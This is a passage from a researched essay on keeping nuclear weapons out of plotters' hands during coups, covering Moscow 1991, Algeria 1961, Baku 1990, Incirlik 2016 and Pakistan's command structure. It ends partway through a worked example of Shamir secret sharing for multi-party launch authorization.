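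Two other accounts suggest that the generals could not have used their briefcases. Tsypkin, drawing on a book by the command-system specialist Valery Yarynich, reports that operators in Moscow deactivated Yazov's and Moiseyev's briefcases once Gorbachev's had disappeared. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes, which made all three useless. Sokov doubts Moiseyev's account because he thinks the alert probably required the briefcase system. The accounts could both be true if the alert came before the deactivation, but Tsypkin does not say when the deactivation happened. Moiseyev also had good reason after the coup to present himself as the man who had kept the weapons safe.

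Sources disagree about whether Moiseyev supported the coup. Tsypkin and many others say he did. The Los Angeles Times also reported this, but after Gorbachev declared that Moiseyev wasn't a supporter and made him defence minister, the paper printed a correction that his support had not been established. If Gorbachev was right, the plotters controlled only one of the two remaining terminals.

### The commanders' pact and the vice president's briefcase

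Three men commanded the services that had strategic nuclear weapons: General Yuri Maksimov of the rocket forces, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force, and the head of the navy. Blair told the senators that they had "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters". Tsypkin, citing "well-informed sources", adds that they agreed to switch the strategic command system to a manual mode. The writer R. W. Johnson, in a book review quoted on the blog Vukutu, credits Maksimov with making the pact.

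The report is credible but hard to confirm. Blair gave it to the Senate within weeks of the coup, and he had good contacts among Soviet specialists. Sokov, who was in touch with an air force staff officer throughout, vouches for Shaposhnikov's opposition. But Shaposhnikov told a Soviet newspaper on 27 August that, after talking to colleagues at the Defence Ministry, he had expected to have trouble finding allies. This doesn't rule out an understanding with two fellow commanders, but it suggests that opponents of the coup spoke carefully.

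The plotters gave no launch order, so nobody had to keep the promise. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) concludes that the armed forces did not mutiny against the plotters or join Yeltsin. On the night of 20 August, after a report on the size of the crowd defending the Russian parliament, Yazov took Shaposhnikov's advice and ordered the troops to halt. The next morning Yazov told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games". The army was slow to use force, as South Korea's was in Seoul in 2024.

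The pact would also have left gaps. Varennikov, one of the plotters, was in charge of the ground forces' short-range nuclear weapons. Pavlov put the number of Soviet tactical weapons at 15,000 and said that they had fewer locks than the strategic ones. Troops generally stored the warheads away from the launchers, in the custody of the directorate that loaded the aircraft near Khabarovsk, but the directorate might well have released them if Yazov had asked. Sokov's evidence suggests that it didn't contest orders from the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff.

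The other gap concerned the land-based missiles. Blair wrote that the General Staff could fire these by remote control from its war rooms, without lower-level commanders or launch crews. Three service chiefs could not have stopped such a launch just by refusing an order. The reported switch to manual mode may have mattered for this reason, if it meant that people in the field had to act before a missile could fire. Blair told the senators it was "unsettling" that the main obstacle had been the opposition of individual commanders.

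The plotters could also have tried to obtain a briefcase for Gennady Yanayev, the vice president, whom they had presented as Gorbachev's successor. According to Blair, Soviet rules called for the military to activate a backup terminal for the president's legal successor if the president died or lost office. There is no evidence that the plotters tried this, and by Tsypkin's account Yanayev had no access to the communications system through which leaders took nuclear decisions. The lack of evidence carries some weight because the prosecutors devoted a whole chapter of their book to the briefcase and would have had good reason to report a spare one in Yanayev's hands.

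Tsypkin explains why the generals would have hesitated. Yanayev's claim to power depended on a parliament that hadn't confirmed him and whose chairman had refused to join the Emergency Committee. Yeltsin was resisting in central Moscow and winning support abroad. Yanayev's hands shook at his press conference, and he was drunk for much of the coup. An officer who activated his terminal risked punishment if Gorbachev came back, and could avoid that risk by doing nothing. Such caution usually helps plotters, but these plotters needed someone in the military to act for them. Blair told the senators that a launch might have been possible if the General Staff had given Yanayev a terminal and at least one service commander had cooperated.

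### A dead president and a captive one

Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to take control of the strategic weapons, and that the weakness was "political, not technical". The KGB ran the president's communications, so it cut him off easily. The officers in charge of the briefcase put up with this because they had learned over decades to fear the KGB.

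His claim about the barriers is too strong. The defence minister, Yazov, was a plotter, and the chief of the General Staff may have been one. Most of the specialists who thought the arsenal was safe relied at least partly on the service commanders' refusal, which was a human decision. Nobody seems to have tried to get past the barriers. Kramer found no sign that any of the plotters had considered using nuclear weapons, and a coup against a Soviet president gave them little reason to. The weapons' safety during the coup is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Yazov had wanted to fire one.

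The evidence that the lawful president lost control is much stronger, and it supports Tsypkin's point about politics. Kirillov had orders to serve only the president, and a general outside his chain of command told him to leave his equipment off. Boldyrev waited overnight. Denisov asked the KGB for a telephone line. All three could tell without a code that something was badly wrong, but nobody with the power to object did so.

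But the design of the system also made the KGB's work easier. A single agency guarded the president and ran his telephones, so the plotters needed only its chairman to isolate him. The designers had also arranged for others to be able to act if the president fell silent, because in a nuclear war his silence would probably mean that he was dead. The system could not distinguish a dead president from one whose captors had cut his telephone line. If Sokov is right about the terminals, the arrest helped to transfer the president's power to two generals, at least one of whom had plotted against him.

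The opposite rule, locking the arsenal whenever the president was out of contact, would have let a saboteur with access to one cable disarm the country. Sokov thinks every nuclear state faces some version of this problem, because each wants a single leader to control the weapons but also wants them to work if that leader is killed. A government can reduce the danger by choosing carefully who takes over. In the Soviet case, the next two people in line were both military officers, with no civilian between them and the weapons.

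Soviet officials insisted afterwards that the nuclear weapons had remained under control. The foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said on 21 August that the strategic missiles had stayed under the control of "the competent bodies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control during the coup. Gorbachev replied, "Absolutely", and said the weapons could not have been out of central control. The second claim may well be true if central control includes the General Staff, but Nunn had asked about the president's own control. Gorbachev also promised "additional measures" to improve the system, and the National Security Archive records that Nunn was not reassured.

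### New guards and new telephone lines

The first reforms dealt with the KGB. In September 1991 the government moved the president's bodyguards into a separate service that answered directly to him. On 24 December Yeltsin created another agency, known by its Russian initials as FAPSI, to run government communications, and it too reported to the president. A further agency took over the leaders' underground bunkers. Anyone who wanted to repeat the isolation of Gorbachev would now have needed help from at least two agencies. But a FAPSI employee told Sokov that the separated services shared information slowly and sometimes not at all.

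Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and his nuclear powers passed to Yeltsin the same day. *Yeltsin Takes Charge of the 'Nuclear Button'* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that Yeltsin assured the world it had nothing to fear from the transfer. The command system otherwise stayed the same. In January 1995 it alerted Yeltsin when radars detected a scientific rocket off Norway, and he used it to confer with his advisers while officers worked out that the rocket was harmless. By Blair's account this took about eight minutes, only a couple of minutes less than the procedure allows for deciding whether to launch.

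In 2003 Vladimir Putin partly reversed Yeltsin's division of the agencies. He returned much of FAPSI, including its electronic eavesdropping, to the KGB's main successor, the Federal Security Service. He moved the division that ran government communications into the Federal Protection Service, which already supplied his bodyguards. Tsypkin thought in 2004 that this made it hard for anyone to cut off Putin's telephones, because the Federal Protection Service is separate from the Federal Security Service and answers only to the president. But Yeltsin had kept the guards and the telephones under different chiefs, and Putin put them back under one. His arrangement therefore protects the president much less against the head of his own guards than against a hostile security service.

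The holders of the terminals have proved harder to change. The prime minister is next in line if the president can't serve, but has no terminal. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian expert on nuclear policy, proposed giving him the chief of the General Staff's terminal, so that a civilian could act if the president disappeared. When Sokov wrote in 2013, nobody had taken up the idea, and the other two terminals were still held by the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the posts Yazov and Moiseyev had held.

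## Nuclear weapons in the path of a revolt: Algeria 1961, the Caucasus 1990, Turkey 2016

The Moscow plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister, so they could try to command nuclear weapons without capturing any. Rebels outside the chain of command have to reach a weapon first, and several times they have come close to one. France exploded a test device in the Algerian desert during a generals' revolt in April 1961. Soviet forces flew weapons out of Azerbaijan in January 1990 after a crowd had blocked the runway. In July 2016 the United States left about 50 bombs in their vaults at a Turkish air base while officers on the Turkish side of the base took part in a coup attempt. No rebels obtained a weapon in any of these cases, mostly for reasons other than coded locks.

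### The French test of April 1961

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 with the help of officers who expected him to keep Algeria French. By April 1961 he was speaking of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April four generals, led by Maurice Challe, seized Algiers. By morning they could count on about 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French military personnel in Algeria.

About 1,500 kilometres to the southwest, at Reggan in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, code-named Gerboise Verte ("green jerboa"). Colonel Celerier, who ran the base, answered to Paris for the tests but to the army's Sahara command for defence and public order. General Jean Thiry, who directed the test, answered to the defence ministry and the French Atomic Energy Commission. When the Sahara commander, General Gustave Mentré, sided with the rebels, his headquarters ordered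 every unit in the region to obey Challe. The rebels never held Reggan, but its officers now had conflicting orders from superiors they normally obeyed.

The fullest account is Tertrais's chapter in the book he edited with Sokolski. The Atomic Energy Commission had first set the test for 24 April or later, then moved it to 1 May because the device wasn't ready. De Gaulle heard about the coup early on 22 April, and before noon officials in Paris were discussing an earlier date with Reggan. Challe also called Thiry, a fellow air force general he knew well, and asked him to hold off on the test. Yves Rocard, one of the fathers of the French bomb, recalled the request as "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague reply and hesitated for about a day.

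The scientists had to test at dawn to get good measurements, and the poor forecast for 24 April gave Thiry a reason to wait, or perhaps an excuse. But the desert was getting hotter every day, and the heat was making the instruments unreliable. Thiry's colleagues also doubted the loyalty of some of the troops. A force of 424 soldiers had come for an exercise planned around the explosion, and armoured units had cheered the news of a possible coup in Paris. Celerier kept the armoured troops out in the sun for hours on the pretext of an exercise.

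The device had to travel about 50 kilometres from the base to the firing tower. By one account, the technical director, Jean Viard, sent out a heavily guarded convoy with nothing on board, while an engineer drove the device's core there in his own small Citroën. In the early hours of 25 April, staff at Reggan cut communications with Algiers so that Paris would be the first to announce the test. They detonated the device at 6:05.

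A classified French report that leaked in 2010 gives several values for the test's yield, from 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons, well below the planned 6 to 18. Pierre Billaud, an engineer in charge of the device, blamed heat and sand-laden wind, which he thought had made the neutrons that start the chain reaction arrive five millionths of a second too early. He said the team would have postponed the test in normal circumstances. The French author Jean-Damien Pô wrote that the neutron system wasn't fully prepared when the order came from Paris.

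### Why France hurried

For decades people said that France had blown up its bomb to keep it from the rebels. The American analyst Donald Brennan published this version in 1968, relying largely on one anonymous participant, as Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points out. The participant also claimed that the scientists had adjusted the device to make sure it went off, even though this lowered its yield. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins repeated the story until he talked to former French officials, and in 2008 he put it in the category of "never happened".

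Tertrais rejects both versions. He finds no evidence that anyone adjusted the device, but he is confident that politics affected the date. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle, including his defence minister, Pierre Messmer, said decades later that de Gaulle had wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais adds that if de Gaulle had feared the device would be captured, he would have ordered his staff to destroy it at once, whatever the weather. Tertrais thinks this fear did influence Thiry, who was closer to the danger, when he decided to go ahead on 25 April despite the wind.

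Some of this testimony is doubtful. Messmer told a seminar in 1992 that, as far as he knew, the rebels had never pressed for a delay, which is hard to reconcile with Challe's call to Thiry. Rocard's account of the call is more convincing, partly because two French journalists had reported in 1961 that Challe wanted a delay. The officials who told Jenkins that nothing had happened may not have known about the call.

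The historian Roxanne Panchasi, in an essay for Jadaliyya (2022), largely accepts Tertrais's account of the timing and his view that the generals had no serious plan to seize the device. She objects more to what most retellings omit. French commanders put nearly 200 soldiers near the explosion, some in trenches and others in tanks, then sent them towards the blast site to see how men and equipment would cope. Algerian workers and people living nearby were also exposed to radiation, and most French accounts barely mention them. Planners had arranged this exercise by February, and it went ahead as intended, which Tertrais takes as a sign that the authorities weren't in a panic.

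Challe's call shows he saw some value in the device, but probably only as an opportunity that arose during the coup. Reggan had few guards, apparently a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes. Even so, Tertrais estimates that the generals would have had to fly in about 1,000 to 1,500 men, and they needed their six reliable regiments to hold the coastal cities.

The rebels would also have captured the device in parts. The core and the explosives were in separate stores 200 to 300 metres apart, and the mechanism for assembling them was in the firing tower 50 kilometres away. To use the device as a weapon, the rebels would have had to design a new way to assemble and detonate it. Viard feared that they would instead use it to bargain with Paris, which wouldn't have required a working bomb.

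Distance and the rebels' shortage of troops were therefore the device's main protection. The explosion came too late to matter, because the four generals had given up at about two that morning, although nobody at Reggan knew it. If the coup had succeeded, they could have taken the device without a fight, since Thiry and the base would have come under their command. Detonation was also an option only because France had a single device on a test site, ready to fire. A government with bombs stored near a city couldn't do the same.

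### Flying the weapons out of Azerbaijan

In January 1990 violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan, where the Soviet military kept tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range and meant for battlefield use or air defence. The main opposition was the Popular Front, a loose movement that included many people who wanted independence. The journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn reported that one of its radicals, Nimet Panakhov, promised at a rally to take control of the Soviet weapons.

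Sokov collected three accounts of attempts to seize Soviet nuclear weapons in the Caucasus. In one, the Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok described an attack on an air defence unit near Baku that looked after nuclear weapons. The attackers captured the unit's commander and exchanged fire with his men but couldn't take the site, apparently because the soldiers had been ordered beforehand to dig trenches. In another, the Cockburns described a 24-hour fight at a naval base that was said to store nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts the torpedoes were there, because the Soviet Navy meant its nuclear weapons for use against the US Navy and faced no comparable enemy on the Caspian. He also thinks these two accounts may describe the same fight.

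The third account is better supported. An anonymous participant gave it in an interview in the summer of 1991, and a source from a different agency confirmed the outline that autumn. At least three Tu-22M3 bombers had come to a military airfield near Baku to take nuclear weapons to Russia. As they prepared to leave with the weapons on board, a crowd of mostly women, children and old men got into the airfield and stood on the runway. The crews then heard that armed men were on their way in trucks or buses.

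The captain of the first bomber decided to use its automatic cannon. The gunner fired into the runway close to the aircraft and then gradually raised his aim, so the line of torn-up concrete moved towards the crowd. People ran, and the bombers took off one after another.

Guards and aircraft protected these weapons, and in none of the accounts did a lock protect them. But the guards could easily have failed. The evacuation at Baku put the weapons on an airfield that unarmed civilians could enter, and it succeeded because a crew was willing to fire towards women and children. If the crew had hesitated, as soldiers often do when they face a crowd, the armed men might have arrived while the bombers were still on the ground. Reluctance of this kind helped to save the constitution in Seoul in 2024, but at Baku it could have led to the loss of a Soviet nuclear weapon.

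The Soviet government seems to have drawn the same lesson. Over the next year it withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons from almost all the republics outside Russia. Sokov believes that by the spring of 1991 they remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, 11 of the 15 successor states therefore had no nuclear weapons to argue over. Sokov thinks the only sure way to protect the weapons is to move them before events get out of control.

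But moving the warheads quickly caused problems. Officers told Sokov that record-keeping had often been poor. Commanders sent warheads to whichever depot was nearby or had room, and some depots ended up holding more than their safety limits allowed. Solving the problem took about 15 years and a three-quarters cut in the number of tactical weapons. Sokov found no evidence that any weapon had gone missing, but poor records make a loss harder to detect.

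### The bombs at Incirlik

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf, 2016), cites unofficial reports that the United States was storing about 50 B61 bombs at the time at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. Both countries had forces at the base, but a Turkish general, Bekir Ercan Van, commanded it.

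A Turkish tanker took off from Incirlik that night to refuel F-16s that would bomb the parliament in Ankara, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016). American aircraft were over Syria and Iraq when the power went out, and staff had to restart the control tower on generators. As the coup collapsed, General Van asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish police arrested him. Over the next few days police occasionally drove onto the base to arrest others, but they never searched American facilities. Mains power came back after about a week.

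The bombs had PALs and lay in vaults beneath aircraft shelters, inside a double fence with cameras and motion sensors that the United States had upgraded the year before. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that about 130 American troops guarded the bombs full-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up*.

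Wesley Clark, a former NATO commander, told the paper that a captured bomb would be like "a block of concrete". Robert Peurifoy, who had designed the first such controls for American weapons in Europe, disagreed. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he said, though he conceded that it might not happen overnight. Clark may have been thinking of the first days after a theft, and Peurifoy of what a thief could do with more time.

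*Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* (Rofer, 2016) supports this reading. Rofer, a former Los Alamos manager, thought thieves might defeat the lock in weeks or months, but not while American forces were hunting them. Woolf also treats the locks as a way to delay an intruder until troops can recover the weapon. She rated the chance of a successful theft as extremely low, even with help from insiders. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was less confident. It called the question of whether the United States could have kept control "unanswerable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

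Nobody seems to have tested either the lock or the guards, as the published accounts describe no attempt on the vaults. The plotters were trying to seize the government, and the bombs were little use for that. No aircraft at Incirlik was ready to deliver them, and attacking the vaults would have started a fight with the United States. The guards probably helped to deter an attack, but the plotters' lack of interest did at least as much to keep the bombs safe that night.

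Rofer mainly addressed the fear of theft and largely left open whether Turkey's own government could take the bombs. A government has far more troops than any group of thieves, and it doesn't need to flee with what it takes. In 1975, during a bitter dispute with Turkey, President Ford and Schlesinger, still defence secretary, discussed the danger that Turkish forces might reach the stored weapons, according to i24NEWS's *Secret Vaults Underground* (2026, in Arabic). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said the American officer on the spot had authority to open fire. That might deter a local commander, but 130 guards couldn't hold out for long against the Turkish army. The lock would then have to last until Washington could persuade or force Turkey to return the bombs, which could take much longer than a coup.

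The Turkish government could also put pressure on the Americans without going near the vaults. It cut the power and, on the day after the coup began, closed its airspace. Clark thought the United States could remove the bombs quickly, but only one American squadron is qualified to fly them, and its transport aircraft would have had to land at Incirlik. Kristensen's *Urgent* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2019) describes satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 of a C-17 transport and armoured vehicles at the gate of the storage area. Kristensen couldn't tell whether they showed real movements or drills.

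That month, after Turkey invaded northern Syria, American officials reviewed plans to evacuate the bombs. One told The New York Times that the bombs were now essentially Erdogan's hostages, because flying them out would in practice end the alliance. Kristensen wanted them out anyway, noting that NATO had survived the removal of American bombs from Greece and England. Woolf had noted two objections to moving them to another ally. The move would raise doubts about America's commitment to Turkey, and the new host would have to consent.

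Some bombs are probably still in Turkey. After the coup attempt, rumours spread that the United States had removed them, but Kristensen's sources told him in 2019 that this was wrong. In March 2026, *Turkey and nuclear weapons*, from the Polish research institute OSW, put the number at 20 to 50. i24NEWS reports that by September 2026 Kristensen and his colleagues put it at 20 to 30. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, estimates that there are only about 100 American bombs in all of Europe, which fits the lower figures. The evidence is indirect, and includes the vaults, security work visible in satellite images, and a 2023 visit by senior officials from the US Air Force office responsible for nuclear deterrence. The Pentagon neither confirms nor denies that the bombs are there.

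In March 2026 the Turkish Armed Forces declared that every facility at Incirlik belongs to Turkey and that Turkish authorities have overall control of the base, according to TRT World's *Incirlik Air Base remains under full Turkish control, military statement says*. OSW writes that the United States keeps full control of the bombs. Both can be true, because the Americans hold the codes needed to use the bombs but would need the Turkish-controlled runway to remove them.

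## Storing weapons in separate parts: Pakistan

The French device at Reggan was in several pieces when the generals revolted in 1961, perhaps only for convenience. A government can also store its weapons in pieces deliberately, so that anyone who wants to use one needs the help of several organizations.

Governments can store nuclear weapons in parts at two levels. They can keep warheads off missiles and aircraft, which specialists call "de-mating". They can also keep the fissile core, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that produces the nuclear explosion, outside the rest of the warhead. A thief who took the warhead without its core would have only conventional explosives, and a thief who took only the core would have to build a bomb around it. For lawful use, the custodian of the cores must release one, technicians must fit it into a warhead, a convoy must take the warhead to a missile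 unit, and the unit must mount and fire it. People at each step can ask who gave the order, and others may notice the convoy.

Pakistan is the usual example of storing nuclear weapons in separate parts. It is also a hard test, because its army has repeatedly taken power and has controlled the nuclear programme for most of the time Pakistan has had weapons.

### The command bodies

In April 1999, about a year after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, presented a plan for a National Command Authority (NCA) to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif. Feroz Hassan Khan, who had joined the army's nuclear staff in 1993, describes it in a chapter of the book that Sokolski and Tertrais edited. The plan had three tiers:

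1. Two committees under the prime minister. One, with five cabinet ministers and the four military chiefs, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The other, with the chiefs and the heads of four scientific organizations, would oversee their development.
2. The Strategic Plans Division (SPD), a military staff that Musharraf had created a few months earlier. It runs the arsenal from day to day and acts as the NCA's secretariat.
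3. The strategic commands of the army, navy and air force, which train and administer the nuclear units but have no operational control over them.

The NCA would decide by consensus, so any member of the committee that decides on use could in principle block a launch. Civilians would outnumber officers on that committee by six to four. But Tertrais wrote in 2013 that few people doubted the military would have the final say. Sharif feared that the plan for the NCA would give the army too large a role, and he asked his foreign minister to examine it. Musharraf overthrew him in October 1999, and the new government announced the NCA in February 2000.

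### Official claims and outside evidence

Feroz Khan credits the SPD with a security force of more than 20,000 troops, strict access controls, and a personnel reliability programme that drew on American training. A 2007 report in *The New York Times* partly supports this account. It said the United States had secretly spent about $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan guard its weapons. That spending is evidence that Pakistan got equipment and advice, but it is little evidence of how well the guards do their job.

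The claims about locks are weaker. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of one of the weapons organizations, said on television in 2012 that he could leave a nuclear weapon on a road for ten months and "no one can use it or detonate it". That would require a very good lock or a missing part. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, American scholars who reviewed Feroz Khan's chapter in the same book, called Mubarakmand's claim absurdly optimistic.

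Feroz Khan's chapter does not describe coded locks or where Pakistan keeps its cores, although he was in a position to know. Secrecy could explain this. Still, the belief that Pakistan stores its weapons in parts seems to rest mainly on what its officials have told outsiders, and no independent observer has been able to check the stores.

Pauly and Sagan had no evidence about how well the SPD screens its staff, so they looked at other Pakistani security organizations. In January 2011 the governor of Punjab was murdered by one of his bodyguards. Insiders also took part in two attempts to kill Musharraf in 2003. Bunn also cites the attacks on army headquarters in Rawalpindi and on the Mehran naval base, where the attackers apparently had inside help. The SPD may choose its people more carefully, but it recruits from the same country and partly from the same armed forces.

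Separation is probably most useful against this kind of insider. A bodyguard needs only his own gun to kill the man he protects, but a disloyal guard at a store of cores would still need a warhead and someone able to assemble the weapon.

### How the army came to hold the arsenal

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the civilian leader who started the weapons programme in 1972, kept the generals out of decisions about it, although the army supplied manpower and buildings. General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew him in July 1977, before Pakistan had a weapon, and moved all nuclear business from the prime minister's office to his own chief of staff. Zia also worried about disloyal insiders, but he judged loyalty partly by religion. He suspected scientists whom the physicist Abdus Salam had recruited of belonging to the Ahmadi minority, and officials sidelined many of them until they had been cleared.

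In August 1988, when Pakistan could already assemble a few nuclear devices at short notice, Zia died in a plane crash with several of his senior generals. The army's vice chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, had taken a different plane and could have declared martial law. Instead he let the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, become acting president, as the constitution required. Ishaq Khan had worked on the nuclear programme since the 1970s, so the lawful successor was also the person who knew most about it.

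Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister that year, had much less control than her father. She said the president and the army never kept her fully informed, but Beg told Feroz Khan that scientists had briefed her in complete detail. The two accounts may describe different periods, because Feroz Khan writes that the president and army grew reluctant to share secrets with her after she accepted a CIA briefing in June 1989 on Pakistan's own programme.

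The army took over Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in July 1993, when its chief, General Abdul Waheed, forced the president and the prime minister to resign after the two had feuded for months. The president, Ishaq Khan, did not trust the interim government with the programme, so before leaving he gave Waheed responsibility for it, along with all the documents. Army headquarters kept both through the next three governments.

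When Musharraf seized power in October 1999, he did not need to capture the nuclear weapons because their custodians already worked for him. Sharif, who had legal authority over the weapons, had just tried to dismiss him, a year after getting rid of the previous army chief, and the army responded by removing Sharif. The Moscow plotters of 1991, by contrast, had cut off a president who had his own terminal and his own officers. Even if Pakistan was storing cores, warheads and missiles separately that night, it made no difference to Musharraf's coup.

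Feroz Khan concludes that Pakistan has never come close to losing control of its arsenal, and that events proved Ishaq Khan right to hand it to the army. If "control" means that no terrorist, mob or rogue unit got a weapon, the record supports him. But by his own account the handover took oversight away from elected representatives, and control survived the 1999 coup because the army itself carried out the coup. There have also been plots inside the army, which in 1995 arrested 40 officers over a planned coup whose leader, Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi, had alleged links to Islamic fundamentalists. Pauly and Sagan ask what would happen if such people took over the high command, when all authority and ability to use the weapons might rest with one army chief.

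Pakistan had also tried spreading power over the programme more widely, with bad results. During the 1990s the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared it informally, and the scientists could go to whichever of them they liked. None of the three had the job of watching A. Q. Khan, who ran the uranium enrichment project, and he used this freedom to sell nuclear technology abroad. After 1999 Musharraf put the scientific organizations under the SPD, which later investigated Khan's network and shut it down. The change made theft and smuggling harder, but it also put the laboratories under the same military staff as the weapons.

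### What readiness does to separation

Separation makes a weapon slower to use and easier for an enemy to destroy, since a few strikes on the stores could leave missiles without warheads. Pauly and Sagan describe the result as a paradox, because moving warheads from locked, guarded bases onto mobile missiles spread around the country makes them safer from an enemy's first strike but more exposed to thieves. A militant attack on India could lead Pakistan to move its weapons out of their bases just when militants were most active.

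Pakistan faced this choice when India mobilized its army in December 2001. According to Feroz Khan, the SPD dispersed nuclear assets into silos, but there were no nuclear deployments during the ten-month standoff. He may mean that the SPD moved the weapons to protect them while keeping them unready for use, but he doesn't give details.

Short-range missiles make it harder to keep warheads and missiles apart. Pakistan sees these missiles as a way to counter a quick, limited Indian invasion, so they have to be near the border when the tanks arrive. A warhead in a distant depot might arrive too late, and a launch order from Islamabad might not get through. Commanders would be under pressure to join the parts early and to let officers in the field decide when to fire. Either step would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a local commander needs to cause a nuclear explosion.

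Storing weapons in separate parts is harder at sea, because a submarine on patrol can't collect a warhead from a depot in a crisis. To have a usable weapon, it must carry all the parts from the day it sails. Custody then depends on the crew's procedures, as it does in Britain, or on a code from shore. Feroz Khan wrote in 2013 that Pakistan was about to complete a "triad" of land, air and sea forces, but how it would divide custody on a submarine isn't public.

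Plotters could use an alert to bring the separated parts together, as the Moscow plotters may have done at the air base near Khabarovsk in 1991. A commander who can order an alert or a realistic exercise may be able to get each organization to deliver its part without telling any of them why.

### One chain of command

In November 2025 Pakistan adopted its 27th Constitutional Amendment, under which the army chief automatically also becomes Chief of Defence Forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. Field Marshal Asim Munir holds both posts. The government also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who had coordinated the three services. An admiral had held that post after Zia's death. The government created a Commander of the National Strategic Command to lead the strategic forces.

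Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), the prime minister appoints the Commander of the National Strategic Command for three years, but only from among army generals and on the army chief's recommendation. He can extend the appointment on the same recommendation, and no court may question either decision. Geo News' *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command* (2026) reports that the prime minister appointed General Aamer Raza, until then the army's chief of general staff, in July 2026. *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*, from the Indian broadcaster Zee News, reports that Raza had never served in the SPD or the army's missile command and was promoted over several more senior officers. Raza now oversees the strategic commands of all three services, which had been separate.

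Parliament passed two more laws on 20 August 2026. One gives Munir operational command of all the armed forces and the power to retire or discharge their personnel, except the service chiefs (Arab News, *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military*). The other gives Munir and Raza seats on the NCA, according to Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure*. Opposition members asked for two or three days to read the bills and walked out when they didn't get them (The Express Tribune, *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act 2010*, 2026).

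Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) argues that Munir will have full command over the SPD. An Asia Times article written before the August laws called much of the worry speculation, because the prime minister still chairs the NCA and the SPD is still its secretariat. Both can be right, since the NCA could keep the legal authority to order a launch while Munir commands the people with the weapons.

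The prime minister, his ministers and the heads of the navy and air force can still object in the National Command Authority, and Munir can't dismiss the other two service chiefs. But he has operational command of the navy and air force and recommends the officer who runs the strategic forces, so in practice most of the people who would have to bring a weapon's parts together now answer to him.

Suppose three organizations hold the parts, and plotters have a one in ten chance of corrupting each. If those chances are independent, the plotters succeed one time in a thousand. If one commander can order all three to cooperate, and that commander has a 5 percent chance of joining the plot, the chance of success rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent. Adding a fourth organization under the same commander would lower it only to about 5.0 percent.

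Giving a civilian agency custody of the cores would add someone outside the army's chain of command. This might help while a coup was still undecided, because the agency could refuse to release them. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto kept the whole programme under civilian control, but that lasted only until Zia replaced him. Once plotters become the government, they are the agency's superiors and can replace anyone who refuses their orders.

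## Cryptographic approval by several key holders

Plotters who took over the government would find a cryptographic key harder to seize than a store of warhead cores. In a threshold scheme, or *m*-of-*n*, any *m* of the *n* people who hold shares of a key can authorize an action, and fewer than *m* cannot. If the scheme requires three of five holders, dismissing one of them doesn't give plotters that person's share.

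Autonomous weapons suit this kind of check because they carry computers that can test an order before acting on it. Instead of a PAL-style code, the order would carry a digital signature, which is a number calculated from the message with a secret key. Anyone with only the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. A captured drone would hold only the public key, so engineers who took it apart couldn't sign new orders.

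### Splitting a secret

Splitting a code in half is a poor way to divide it, because someone who held two digits of a four-digit PAL combination had only 100 combinations left to try out of 10,000. Padlocks can enforce a stricter rule, but they require many locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. They need 462 locks, because every group of five must face a lock that none of them can open, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

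Shamir's method replaces the locks with arithmetic. Two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola, so a parabola can hide a secret that takes three people to recover. Suppose the secret is 11 and there are five holders. A dealer, meaning whoever sets up the scheme, picks two random numbers, here 3 and 7, and writes

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 7x².

The arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on.

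| Holder | f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 11 |
| 3 | 83 | 15 |
| 4 | 135 | 16 |
| 5 | 201 | 14 |

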